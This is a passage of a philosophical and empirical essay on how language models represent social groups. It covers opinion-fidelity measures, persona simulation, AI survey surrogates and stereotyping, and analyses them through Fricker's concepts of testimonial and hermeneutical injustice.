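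## What it means for a model to represent a group's standpoint

People who say a language model represents a group badly may be describing different failures. The model's answers may not match the spread of opinions among the group's members. The answers may sound like an outsider's idea of a member. The model may lack the concepts that members use, or leave them out, as the hospital chatbot did with the Akan patient's *okra*. Or it may convey nothing of the group's standpoint, which in feminist philosophy means a critical understanding of society worked out from the group's position in it.

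A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a model in 1974 had perfectly matched the opinions that American women would have given a pollster about their working lives. It would still have been useless to Carmita Wood, because those women had no shared concept of sexual harassment, a concept that Lin Farley's group named the following year.

### Standpoints and opinions

Standpoint theory began as an adaptation of the Marxist idea that workers are better placed than owners to understand how capitalism works. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and other feminists applied this idea to women. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about Black women as "outsiders within". Those who worked as servants in white households saw the families up close without belonging to them, and so noticed things that the families did not notice about themselves.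 Harding argued that scholars in dominant positions tend not to check the assumptions they share. Research that starts from the lives of marginalised people exposes some of these assumptions, which she argued makes it more objective.

Harding treats a standpoint as something people achieve through political effort and shared reflection, whereas anyone has a perspective simply by living somewhere. The theory therefore does not imply that every member of a marginalised group understands society better than other people do. The philosopher Alison Wylie likewise denies that all members of a group share some essential nature or that oppression automatically gives them superior knowledge, two ideas that critics often attribute to the theory. In Wylie's version, whether a social position helps someone know something depends on the position and the subject. An office cleaner may know a great deal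 about how the firm treats its junior staff but nothing special about its pension fund.

This makes a standpoint difficult for developers to target. The more closely a model matches women's opinions, the more it reflects the views of women who reject feminist analysis altogether. Developers who want the model to represent an analysis instead of average opinion have to choose among several, since Black feminists, socialist feminists and conservative women's organisations have all claimed to speak from women's lives. Standpoint theorists would judge these claims by how people arrived at each understanding and how much it explains, which takes argument and not just survey data. More modestly, a model can describe a standpoint accurately and name the people who developed it, without having achieved a standpoint of its own.

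### Matching the spread of opinions

Most measurements concern opinions, because polls provide human answers to compare with a model's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established the usual approach in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They then compared the probability each model assigned to each answer with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

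For the comparison they used the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each set of answers is a row of piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. The order of the answers therefore affects the result. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is much closer to the group than one that answers "not at all", but a measure that ignores order would score the two the same.

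In an invented example of the calculation, ten people in each of two groups answer a question on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A model playing ten members of either group answers 3 every time.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in group A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| People in group B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Model, for either group | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

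Turning the model's answers into group A's means moving two answers two steps (one to each end of the scale) and four answers one step. That is eight steps for ten answers, a distance of 0.8. For group B, only four answers have to move, one step each, so the distance is 0.4. Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by its largest possible value, which is 4 on this scale, and subtract the result from 1. The model then scores 0.8 for group A and 0.9 for group B. Both scores look good, and the model matches each group's average answer exactly, even though it gives every person the same opinion.

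By this measure, each of the 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the nine models did. Telling a model which group to imitate usually brought its answers slightly closer to that group's, but it still matched some groups better than others. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was the most extreme, with an approval rating for Joe Biden above 99 per cent. These models are now several generations old and their scores are of historical interest, but the method has stayed relevant for longer.

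Newer models still tend to get the average answer roughly right while misrepresenting how groups differ. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.6 Terra on four questions from the World Values Survey, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents in five countries into as many as 687 small groups by age, sex, education and other traits. Across 164 tests, the median accuracy, which they calculated from the Wasserstein distance much as in the example, was 0.83. They also checked whether groups that resembled each other in the survey resembled each other in the model's answers. The median score on this measure was 0.06, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A rule that predicted the same average answer for every group matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164 tests. The evidence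 is limited to four questions, all put to the models in English, but it shows why a high accuracy score is weak evidence that a model has captured any particular group.

Models also have trouble representing combined identities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked eight models how many of 1,000 imaginary Americans with one, two or three stated traits, such as being Black and Republican, would choose each answer to Pew's questions. They compared the results with the answers of real respondents who had the same traits. They reasoned that a model makes characteristic errors about each trait, so if it uses both traits in a pair, its answers should show both sets of errors. In 75 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the errors for one trait explained the answers better than the two sets combined.

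That percentage has to be compared with a baseline, because random variation would sometimes make a model that used both traits appear to favour one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos constructed artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's own errors and estimated that a model that always combined the traits would score about 40 per cent on this test, while one that always dropped a trait would score about 84. GPT-4o-mini scored 78. The opinions of real subgroups were close to a simple sum of the effects of their traits, so the models failed at a fairly simple task. Race and religion were the traits most often lost relative to their real influence on opinion, and the loss fell on minorities. GPT-4o-mini kept Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, Jewish and atheist identities 19 to 23 percentage points less often than their influence warranted, and kept White identity 16 points more often.

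Any comparison with a small group also has to allow for chance, since two random halves of the same group will not answer identically. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) gives an example from a questionnaire on whether people believe the world is just. The distance between halves of the human sample was 0.05, while simulated samples were on average 0.19 from the human sample. The simulated distances ranged from 0.04 to 0.36 depending on how the researchers set up the model, so the best set-ups matched the human sample about as closely as another group of people would have.

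Survey answers from a small group vary by chance, and allowing for this can reverse a finding about how well a model represents the group. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models were less consistent when playing people whose views clash with expectation, such as a conservative who is open to immigration. Rennard and Xypolopoulos at first saw something similar for Republican atheists, whose simulated answers had an error of 0.277, roughly the share of people who would have to change their answer. But they attributed 0.099 of that to the small number of Republican atheists in the survey, and the remaining 0.178 was lower than the error for a typical group. The two findings do not quite conflict, because one concerns written answers and the other multiple choice. Anyone who reports that a model does worst on rare groups should still check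 how many real people the comparison is based on.

Opinion surveys have another limit, which better statistics cannot remove. Respondents choose among answers worded by the survey's designers, so a model can match a group's answers to every question and still lack the concepts its members would have used to describe the problem themselves.

### Sounding like a member

Open-ended questions come closer to that. For *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people in the United States. Some answered as members of their own group, and others answered as they imagined members of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions when prompted to adopt 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. The researchers used six measures of similarity to test whether each model's text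 was closer to members' answers or to outsiders' imitations.

When asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in America today, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. For non-binary people, the figure was 16 of 24. On political questions, the figures were 27 and 32 of 48, respectively. The six measures were applied to the same texts, so the comparisons are repeated checks on a single set of answers rather than 24 or 48 separate experiments. The effect disappeared on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

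GPT-4's reply about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, illustrates what the numbers measure. It mentions "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is where a sighted person imagining blindness might well start. Even if the opinion that followed had exactly matched the views of blind Americans, the reply would still have sounded like an outsider's idea of them.

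Wang and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. Online text rarely records who wrote it. The words "a blind person" appear in text about blind people, much of it written by others, so a prompt containing those words tends to produce outsiders' descriptions. They did not test this explanation by training a model differently, but it fits one of their odder results. On the question about life in America, the White persona resembled outsiders' imitations most consistently, in 23 of 24 comparisons. This fits the explanation because White Americans seldom mention their own race in writing, and other people mention it more.

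The moral objection is that outsiders have often misrepresented the groups they speak for. Wang and colleagues note that many people with autism wanted accommodation and less stigma, while relatives and carers pressed for medical treatment. They also mention studies in which sighted people wore blindfolds to learn what blindness is like, but did not behave as blind people do.

The same experiment found that the models' answers were less varied than people's. In 100 attempts at a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered three of the five positions possible for human answers. When asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant wrote about using both he/him and they/them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the opposite, that simulated groups were more varied than real ones. Differences in method probably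 explain much of the disagreement. A model that writes one answer at a time tends to repeat the most likely one, whereas a model that has to distribute 1,000 people across the options assigns some to each.

A model can also match the overall spread of people's answers but tie those answers too closely to a trait such as political leaning. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measures how much of the variation in answers such a trait explains, first among real people and then among simulated ones. If political leaning explains a tenth of the variation among people and half of it in the model, the model greatly exaggerates how well people's politics predict their answers.

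Giving a model a persona may change little beyond its vocabulary. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) had six open models write short texts about people such as a German who is always on time. Each model wrote as a default assistant and as 11 personas defined by politics or generation, such as a conservative or a Baby Boomer. The wording varied, but all the personas wrote at about the same level of generality as the assistant. Following long-standing work in psychology, Sommerauer and colleagues treat general language as a sign of stereotyping. But the language was just as general when the German had a randomly chosen trait, such as hating mice, so the measure may be detecting blandness instead. Either way, a conservative persona that writes like the default assistant with a few words changed does not sound much like a conservative.

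### Whether the errors fall equally

A model can perform well on average but much worse for one group than for another. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined this by comparing 193 human raters with five open models in a study of stereotypes about 50 groups defined by combinations of identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, including Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the human raters did, and privileged groups, such as White heterosexual men, more positively.

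The average Wasserstein distance between human and model ratings was roughly 0.5 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32. The baseline is the distance between different traits within the human ratings. Arif Khan and colleagues treat it as the noise in the human sample, although comparing random halves of the raters would have been a more direct check.

The Fidelity Parity Ratio, introduced to compare groups, fell below four fifths for all five models on disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. This threshold resembles one in American employment guidelines, under which regulators generally suspect discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than four fifths of the highest group's rate.

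The study's abstract gives the threshold but not the formula for the ratio, and how alarming the result is depends on that formula. In the five-point scale example, the model scored 0.8 for group A and 0.9 for group B. Dividing the lower score by the higher gives 0.89, above the four-fifths threshold. Dividing the smaller distance by the larger, 0.4 by 0.8, gives 0.5, far below the threshold, although the answers are the same. *Synthia* (2025) avoids ratios and subtracts the smallest distance from the largest, which here gives a gap of 0.4. The finding that all five models served groups unequally on the same five dimensions is therefore more informative than the fact that they crossed a particular threshold.

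The raters judged the 50 groups, so their answers are opinions about those groups, not the groups' accounts of themselves. A model that reproduced all 193 people's answers perfectly would also reproduce their prejudices. Fidelity here means accuracy about, for example, what people think of transgender women. A researcher studying stereotypes needs that accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the model can convey what transgender women think. The models' extra negativity is still worrying, because if a hearer picks up an unfavourable stereotype from a model and then doubts the word of someone the stereotype describes, the ordinary conditions for what Fricker calls testimonial injustice are met.

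### When nobody asks

Much of this research exists because scientists and companies have begun to use models instead of survey respondents. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, Crockett and Messeri describe the hope that these "AI surrogates" will let researchers study more diverse populations than they can recruit. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that one round of a large American survey may contain about thirty Black Republicans. A model can simulate a thousand cheaply. Researchers therefore have the most reason to use surrogates for the groups with the fewest real respondents to check them against.

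The wrong here may be pre-emptive testimonial injustice, the kind that Fricker saw in the court's outdated list of expert witnesses. It is easy to miss because nobody has made a statement that was then disbelieved. The people who were not asked may never learn that anyone was making enquiries.

A researcher who replaces all respondents with a model to save money has not shown the prejudice that Fricker's account of testimonial injustice requires. The accusation is more plausible when a research team interviews the people who are easy to reach and simulates the rest, and stronger still if the team assumes that the people it leaves out are so predictable that asking them would add nothing. No individual needs to hold that assumption, since a company might build it into the way it commissions surveys. Someone making the accusation would still have to show that prejudice, and not the budget,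 explains who gets left out.

Accuracy would not remove the problem. Fricker borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edward Craig between informants, who tell others things, and sources of information, from which others draw their own conclusions, as a forester reads a tree's age from its rings. She thinks that treating people only as sources when they could have been informants fails to respect them as knowers. Relying on a model trained on what a group's members once wrote treats them in roughly this way, because they cannot refuse to answer, object to the question or mention something the researcher had not thought of. Wang and colleagues similarly hold that the decision to stop listening to people directly would need justifying even if models had no technical faults.

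Replacing respondents to a multiple-choice survey with a model loses less than replacing interviewees, because somebody who ticks a box for Pew has little chance to object to the question. Some people go unheard with or without a model, because no funder will pay for a survey of thirty thousand people to reach enough of them. Wang and colleagues accept models as surrogates in some circumstances, such as trying out a questionnaire before giving it to people or sparing participants distressing material.

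Surrogates can also be based on interviews with real people. Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026), which is about disability, objects that such a performance presupposes participants from well-documented populations. This underrates the design, because the participants served as informants before they were simulated, though the method offers no such simulation of anyone who was never interviewed.

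The scientific value of replacing human participants with models is also uncertain. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models replaced participants who judged whether political headlines were accurate, with or without feedback from an AI system. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, but others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. The models were also unreliable about how strongly effects vary between groups, so a researcher would still need human participants to find out whether, for example, older readers respond differently.

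### Older, religious and conservative people

Models have poorly represented some groups that writers on epistemic injustice do not usually have in mind. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models scored low for people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. They also list Mormons among the groups that the models matched badly. The political pattern depended on the model. Davinci, which OpenAI had trained only on text, scored 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.774 for liberal ones. Text-davinci-003, which had also been through preference training, scored lower for both, at 0.661 and 0.721, with a larger drop for very conservative Americans.

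The best argument that older, widowed, very religious or conservative people are hermeneutically marginalised is based on how the model is made rather than on its answers. Raters' choices in preference training affect how a chatbot describes the world to its users, so this training may be becoming one of the places where people make shared meanings. OpenAI reported almost no raters over 65 for an earlier system, and Santurkar and colleagues suggest that widowed and very religious people may be similarly hard to recruit through the usual agencies. For conservatives, one could add that they are a minority among American academics and journalists, two professions that Fricker names as makers of meaning.

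However, a poor match in the outputs is unreliable evidence of exclusion. Wang and colleagues' most lopsided result was for White people, and nobody would infer from it that White Americans have had little say in the country's concepts. Results for religion were mixed: GPT-4o-mini kept Protestant and Catholic identities 4 to 6 points more often than their influence on opinion justified, but dropped Jewish and atheist ones in the same tests. Conservatives hold a great deal of power in politics and law, which are also on Fricker's list, and have put "religious liberty" and "pro-life" into everyday use. Fricker also requires the exclusion to be coerced, and people disagree about how much conservatives stay out of universities because of hostility rather than a preference for other work.

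These points are reasons not to call conservatives or Christians marginalised in general. But on Fricker's definition, a group can be marginalised with respect to one area of experience. Suppose a Latter-day Saint tells her employer's chatbot that she cannot work on Sundays because of her calling, which in her church means an unpaid post to which local leaders appoint a member. The chatbot writes in a summary for her manager that she is thinking of changing career. She has an interest in being understood, and she is harmed because the manager lacks her concept of a calling. This would be hermeneutical injustice if Latter-day Saints had been shut out of the practices through which the manager might have learned the concept. Otherwise it would be a harmful misunderstanding, and letting her correct the summary might be enough to remedy it.

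A conservative who tells a chatbot that taxes are too high and gets a lecture in reply has been understood, even though the chatbot disagrees. He may have a fair complaint about bias, but there is no gap in shared concepts. If someone discounts his word because he is a conservative, the complaint is about credibility, and Fricker separates systematic from incidental cases of this kind. Systematic testimonial injustice comes from a prejudice that affects people in many parts of life, such as work, education and the courts. Her example of the incidental kind is a scientist whose journal referees are prejudiced against a research method. A conservative who meets prejudice in a sociology department but not at the bank or before a judge is closer to the scientist, though the harm can still be serious. His case is also harder to judge than one about race, because political identity consists partly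 of opinions, and a hearer may doubt an opinion for reasons unrelated to the person who holds it.

Older people have the strongest claim, at least where old age itself is the subject. As a generation they have considerable power, since they fill many seats in legislatures and spent decades in the professions that shape public meanings. But the people who know most about living with dementia or in a care home have largely left those professions, and many of them write little online. Others have often supplied the concepts. Robert Butler, the psychiatrist who coined the word "ageism" in 1969, was 42 at the time. A care home might use a chatbot to record residents' complaints, and the chatbot might turn a woman's account of staff talking over her head into a note that she was confused. Applying Fricker's theory to this case would mean establishing whether people like her had been kept from shaping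 how the rest of society understands dependence. Santurkar and colleagues' low score for the over-65s would not show this. Someone would have to find out who wrote the guidance on care, who designed the chatbot's categories, and whether either had consulted any residents.

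## When a link between identity and politics is a stereotype, and whom it wrongs

A model that describes the members of an ethnic or religious group as left-wing may be right. Fricker's neutral definition still counts the link as a stereotype if enough people make it, since it allows stereotypes to be accurate and harmless. For example, Black American voters have favoured the Democrats by a wide margin for decades, and a pollster does not wrong anyone by saying so.

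The risk grows when someone applies the link to a particular person. Beeghly (2021), in *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, defines stereotyping a group as characterising it as a whole, and stereotyping an individual as judging that person by real or apparent membership of a group. The pollster only characterises the group, whereas a chatbot that assumes a Black user wants campaign material for a Democrat judges an individual. Even if 85 per cent of a group's members vote for the left, anyone who assumes that each member does will be wrong about one in seven of them.

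### Fricker's definition, clause by clause

Fricker's definition of a negative prejudicial stereotype, quoted in Maitra's *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice* (2010), requires a widely held, disparaging association between a social group and an attribute. The association must also resist counter-evidence to some degree, and that resistance must come from "an ethically bad affective investment", such as contempt for the group.

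Suppose a model regularly writes that members of group G lean left. It may be repeating a stereotype that many people hold, or it may link G with the left because of some quirk in its training, when hardly anyone else does. In the second case there is no existing stereotype, but the model could create one if enough users came to believe what it wrote. Researchers would have to survey people as well as test the model to find out which is true.

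The association may also not be disparaging. Being left-wing is not a defect, and many of G's members may be proud of it. Any insult often lies in the explanation. Explaining that G's members vote left because they do as their leaders tell them belittles them as thinkers, while explaining that they vote left because a left-wing party repealed a law aimed at them credits them with a reason. A researcher who only counts how often a model's outputs describe G as left-wing will miss this difference. However, Fricker's broader category of identity prejudice includes favourable judgements, so someone who admires G's politics can be prejudiced too.

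Resistance to counter-evidence is easier to test. A researcher could give the model a reliable survey in which most of G's members vote conservative, then ask about G again. The researcher could also have a user mention being a conservative member of G, then check whether the model's later answers return to the usual assumption. Maitra points out that even a true stereotype can be prejudicial on Fricker's definition, because its holder might have kept it whatever the evidence.

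The charge against the model fails on the last clause, which requires a bad emotional investment. Fricker illustrates the clause with Solomon, who grows up in an isolated community believing that women cannot think abstractly. He has never met a woman who does, and the local library is full of books by men. So far, his belief may have been an honest mistake. He becomes prejudiced if he leaves, meets women who are abstract thinkers, and keeps his belief out of something like contempt. A newly trained model resembles Solomon before he leaves. It has learned from whatever its developers collected, and nobody has shown that dislike of G sustains the association.

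Developers are better candidates for the charge of prejudice, particularly if Maitra is right that Fricker's definition is too narrow. Maitra imagines David, who thinks black people are lazy because the black residents of his building are out of work. He would change his mind if he met his many black neighbours who have jobs, but he avoids them because he dislikes black people. David never encounters counter-evidence, so he does not resist it, yet he seems plainly prejudiced. Developers would be negligent in a similar way if they never compared a model's claims about a group's politics with surveys that anyone can download. Their motive would still matter, because a company that checks such claims for no group has not shown contempt for any particular one, whereas a company that checks them for other groups but does not bother with one comes closer.

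### Prejudice in the society or the text

Fricker allows that a prejudice can lie in a procedure, as with the court's outdated list of experts. Maitra argues further that testimonial injustice usually has a structural side. Tom Robinson's jurors disbelieved him partly because racist stereotypes were so familiar and powerful in their society.

Maitra's hardest case for Fricker is Arthur, a black man in a segregated world where black people get little schooling. Arthur has taught himself accounting and applies for a job with Simon, a white businessman, who does not believe Arthur can do the work. Simon's assumption is reliable in that world and does not come from his own prejudice. On Fricker's account, Arthur has merely had bad luck. But every other employer is likely to make the same assumption and disbelieve what Arthur says about his abilities. Maitra thinks Arthur may well suffer testimonial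 injustice, because there is prejudice in the social arrangements that made the stereotype reliable.

An accurate link between G and the left could have a similar history. If conservative parties shut out G's members for generations, the parties treated them with contempt, and a model that learned the resulting voting pattern repeats the effects of that contempt. But the same link could enter the training text through pollsters' reports, hostile newspaper columns or the writing of G's own activists. The model's output looks much the same in each case, so the output alone cannot establish that there is prejudice behind it.

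### How a rare view becomes an emblem

An exaggerated stereotype can also come from an author who isn't prejudiced. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) starts from the "kernel of truth" hypothesis, that stereotypes exaggerate real differences between groups. It attributes the exaggeration to representativeness, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. When people think about a group, they first recall whatever distinguishes it from other groups, and then overestimate how common that is. For example, only about 10 per cent of Irish people have red hair, but that is a larger share than in most countries, so red hair comes to mind when people think of the Irish.

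For political views, the measure of representativeness is a ratio:

Pr(view | group) / Pr(view | other groups)

The ratio is the share of the group that holds the view divided by the share of everyone else who holds it. In an invented example, members of a group G and other people choose among three policies on rented housing.

| Policy | Share of G | Share of others | Ratio | Believed share of G |
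|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalise all rented homes | 10% | 2% | 5 | 36% |
| Cap rents | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 51% |
| Leave rents to the market | 30% | 48% | 0.625 | 13% |

The last column uses one of several formulas that Bordalo and colleagues propose. It multiplies each true share by its ratio, which gives 50, 72 and 18.75, and then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The formula raises the ratio to a power that sets how strongly representativeness distorts belief. The table uses a power of 1, and a power of 0 would leave beliefs accurate. Nationalisation becomes the stereotypical view of the group although nine in ten of G's members prefer something else. The stereotype most obscures the members who disagree with it, since other people believe that 13 per cent of members favour the free market when 30 per cent do.

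The emblem also depends on the comparison group. Bordalo and colleagues note that the Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans, but a likelier stereotype when they are compared with the Scots is that they are Catholic. If the other people in the table belonged to a movement in which 20 per cent wanted nationalisation, the ratio for nationalisation would fall to 0.5 and the policy would no longer distinguish G.

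Bordalo and colleagues tested this with groups that nobody could have had feelings about. Participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, beside 25 cartoon boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colours, 35 per cent of participants picked a group's less common colour as its most common one. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green and only boys wore blue, 46 per cent made this mistake. The effect appeared in five of six samples that used designs like this, but in only three of five that used a more complicated design.

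Bordalo and colleagues also used surveys in which Americans gave their own positions and guessed those of liberals and conservatives, or of the two main parties. People overestimated the gap between the two sides in 109 of 111 comparisons. The exaggeration tended to be larger on issues where answers at the conservative end of the scale had a higher ratio of conservatives to liberals. The researchers give two examples of how distinctive answers can distort guesses. Asked how far caring for someone weak or vulnerable matters to right and wrong, conservatives averaged 4.21 on a six-point scale, but other people guessed 3.15. Low answers most distinguished conservatives from liberals, but they were not the answers conservatives gave most often. On whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, the most distinctive conservative answer was also the most common, and the guesses were off by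 only 0.09 points.

In the research that Bordalo and colleagues review, people exaggerate political differences fairly consistently, but many studies of race and gender find roughly accurate beliefs. An association between an ethnic group and a party involves beliefs about both ethnicity and politics, so the findings about liberals and conservatives are not enough to determine how much people exaggerate it.

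This account creates a difficulty for Fricker's definition. In an earlier version of the paper, Bordalo and colleagues add that people who think in this way overreact to information that confirms a stereotype, ignore information that contradicts it, and replace the stereotype only if the group's most distinctive trait changes. This resistance to counter-evidence comes from the way memory works and requires no ill will. A false belief about G that resists counter-evidence could therefore greatly harm G's members without being prejudicial in Fricker's sense.

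### How models place the American parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, looked for the same kind of exaggeration in six models, the newest from 2024. They used ten questions from a long-running survey of American voters and a questionnaire about moral values that 919 people answered. One survey question uses a scale from 1 (government health insurance) to 7 (private insurance). Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on it, and Jeoung and colleagues asked the models to place each party.

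On the voter survey, the models generally placed Republicans further right and Democrats further left than the parties' supporters placed themselves. They also exaggerated these positions more than human respondents did when placing the parties. The results for moral values were less uniform. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, underestimated how much Republicans care about authority, loyalty and purity.

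To measure the exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues took an equation from Bordalo and colleagues. Rearranged, it reads:

predicted Republican position = real Republican position + γ × (real Republican position − real Democratic position)

If γ (gamma) is 0, the prediction is accurate. Suppose Republicans actually average 4.5 on a question and Democrats 3.5. Human respondents had an average γ of 0.44, so they would predict a Republican average of 4.94. GPT-4, with a γ of 0.89, would predict 5.39, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with a γ of 1.66, would predict 6.16. These γ values are averages, and γ varied widely between questions.

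Some of what the study counts as exaggeration may be correct. The models placed the parties, but the supporters placed themselves, and a party's programme can be further from the centre than its average supporter. The comparison with human respondents does not remove this doubt, because a model may represent the programmes more accurately than most voters do.

A second measure relates the exaggeration to how distinctive a party's most distinctive answers are. It was positive for Democrats in all six models but negative for Republicans on the voter survey in GPT-4 and Llama 2. It is also weaker evidence for representativeness than Bordalo and colleagues had, because they checked whether people exaggerated more on issues where the distinctive answers had higher ratios. Jeoung and colleagues appear to average a value for each question, so a positive result mainly shows that the model erred in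 the expected direction.

They also tried three changes to the prompt. The first warned the model about the representativeness shortcut, the second asked it to give reasons, and the third showed it its own answer with the warning and asked for a revision. They compared the changes using κ (kappa), which is the model's ratio for the answer it treats as most distinctive of a party, divided by the share of real supporters who gave that answer. A high κ means that the model strongly associates the party with an answer that few of its supporters give. The table shows the results for the voter survey, where the supporters' own answers produce a κ of 17.8.

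| Model | No change | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

Jeoung and colleagues report that κ was consistently highest when the prompt was unchanged. This is true of the first five models in the table, but the warning raised Llama 3's κ. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also started below the supporters' own figure, so there was little to correct. A lower κ does not guarantee accuracy either, because κ concerns a party's most distinctive answer rather than its average position.

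The result closest to testimonial injustice comes from a preliminary test of whether models can tell true statements from false ones. Telling a model the speaker's party did not clearly improve its accuracy, but its accuracy varied with the party named. A newsroom that used such a model to check claims might treat equally reliable speakers differently. That would be testimonial injustice only if prejudice explained the difference.

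Parties are also an easy case, because people join them for their politics. People don't become Black or Jewish by agreeing with a political programme, so a member of an ethnic group who rejects its usual politics has much less reason than a dissenting party member to expect the label to mislead others about their views.

### Distorting concepts without a gap

Falbo argues that accounts of hermeneutical injustice built around missing concepts are too narrow, because people can suffer it even when every concept they need is in general use. In the main example, Brock Turner, a student swimmer at Stanford University, sexually assaulted Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. Miller knew what he had done to her, and everybody involved had the concept of a rapist, but many people would not apply it to Turner because he fitted another concept, the "golden boy". His father wrote to the judge about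 his sporting talent, and a friend wrote that he was not a monster. The judge sentenced him to six months in jail, and he served three.

Falbo draws on a pattern of reasoning that the philosopher Kate Manne identified: golden boys are not rapists, he is a golden boy, and therefore he is not a rapist. The distorting concept, "golden boy", either overrides the accurate one, "rapist", or stops people from considering it. Similarly, Aimee in *Sex Education* had the concept of sexual assault but did not apply it.

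Falbo calls cases like Carmita Wood's negative hermeneutical injustice, because they result from a lack of concepts, and cases like Miller's positive, because they result from the presence of oppressive ones. Marginalisation remains part of the explanation, but some groups have less say not only in coining concepts but also in how people revise them and when they apply them. A new word would not have helped Miller. Falbo thinks that people have to dislodge the distorting concepts, and that this usually takes a social movement.

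Turner's friend wrote that "rape on campuses isn't always because people are rapists". The friend could refuse to call Turner a rapist without denying what had happened. That is a failure to apply a concept, and better evidence about that night might not have corrected it. A critic could reply that Miller's case is simply testimonial injustice, since people understood her accusation and did not believe it. Falbo agrees that the distorting concepts lowered Miller's credibility, but disbelief does not fully describe what the friend wrote.

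### A letter about the minimum wage

A political stereotype can similarly displace an accurate concept. For example, Denise, a Black woman who owns a hair salon in Ohio, might write to her state representative to oppose a bill that would raise the minimum wage. She explains that, as a Black business owner, she has watched rising costs close shops in her neighbourhood and fears for the women she employs. The office uses a language model to summarise its post, and the model describes her as a Black constituent who is worried about low pay and supports the bill.

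Rachel Fraser's work on inference, which helped explain why Wood could not make herself understood at the benefits office, applies here too. In *The Ethics of Metaphor*, Fraser (2018) developed a model to explain political objections to metaphors, such as feminists' objections to "rape metaphors". If people often say that one football team raped another, hearers come to associate "rape" with an embarrassing defeat, and the word conveys less of what a victim needs it to. The word is still available, but people draw different inferences from it. The inferences people readily draw from a concept make up its inferential network.

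Denise mentions her race so that the reader will infer that she knows what the bill would do to Black-owned shops. If the model has learned a strong link between being Black and supporting higher wages, the same words lead the model to infer that she supports the bill. In Falbo's terms, the stereotype pre-empts the concept of an opponent of the bill, which the model readily applies to other letters. Denise could avoid the misunderstanding by leaving out her race, but she would lose part of her argument. Kristie Dotson uses the term "testimonial smothering" for cases where speakers limit their testimony to what they think an audience can take in.

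The office could check this diagnosis by resubmitting the letter, first with "white" in place of "Black" and then with no mention of race. If only the summary of the original is wrong, the identity label is probably responsible, whereas errors in all three summaries would mean the model is generally poor at summarising.

Even then, Denise may not have suffered a hermeneutical injustice. A distorting association frustrated her interest in being understood, but the association would also have to result from marginalisation. Black Americans have often had too small a part in journalism and law. However, Black politicians, churches and activists did much to create the link between Black voters and the Democrats. The relevant marginalisation might therefore be that of Black conservatives, within Black institutions as well as outside them. That claim would need evidence, and some Black conservatives,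 such as the economist Thomas Sowell and the Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas, have been very prominent.

A small change to the case makes it about credibility. Suppose the summary states Denise's position correctly but adds that an industry lobby may have written her letter, and the model does not add this to its summaries of similar letters from white owners. She is now understood, but her word counts for less. This would be testimonial injustice if a prejudice in the office, or in the procedure it has adopted, explained the difference.

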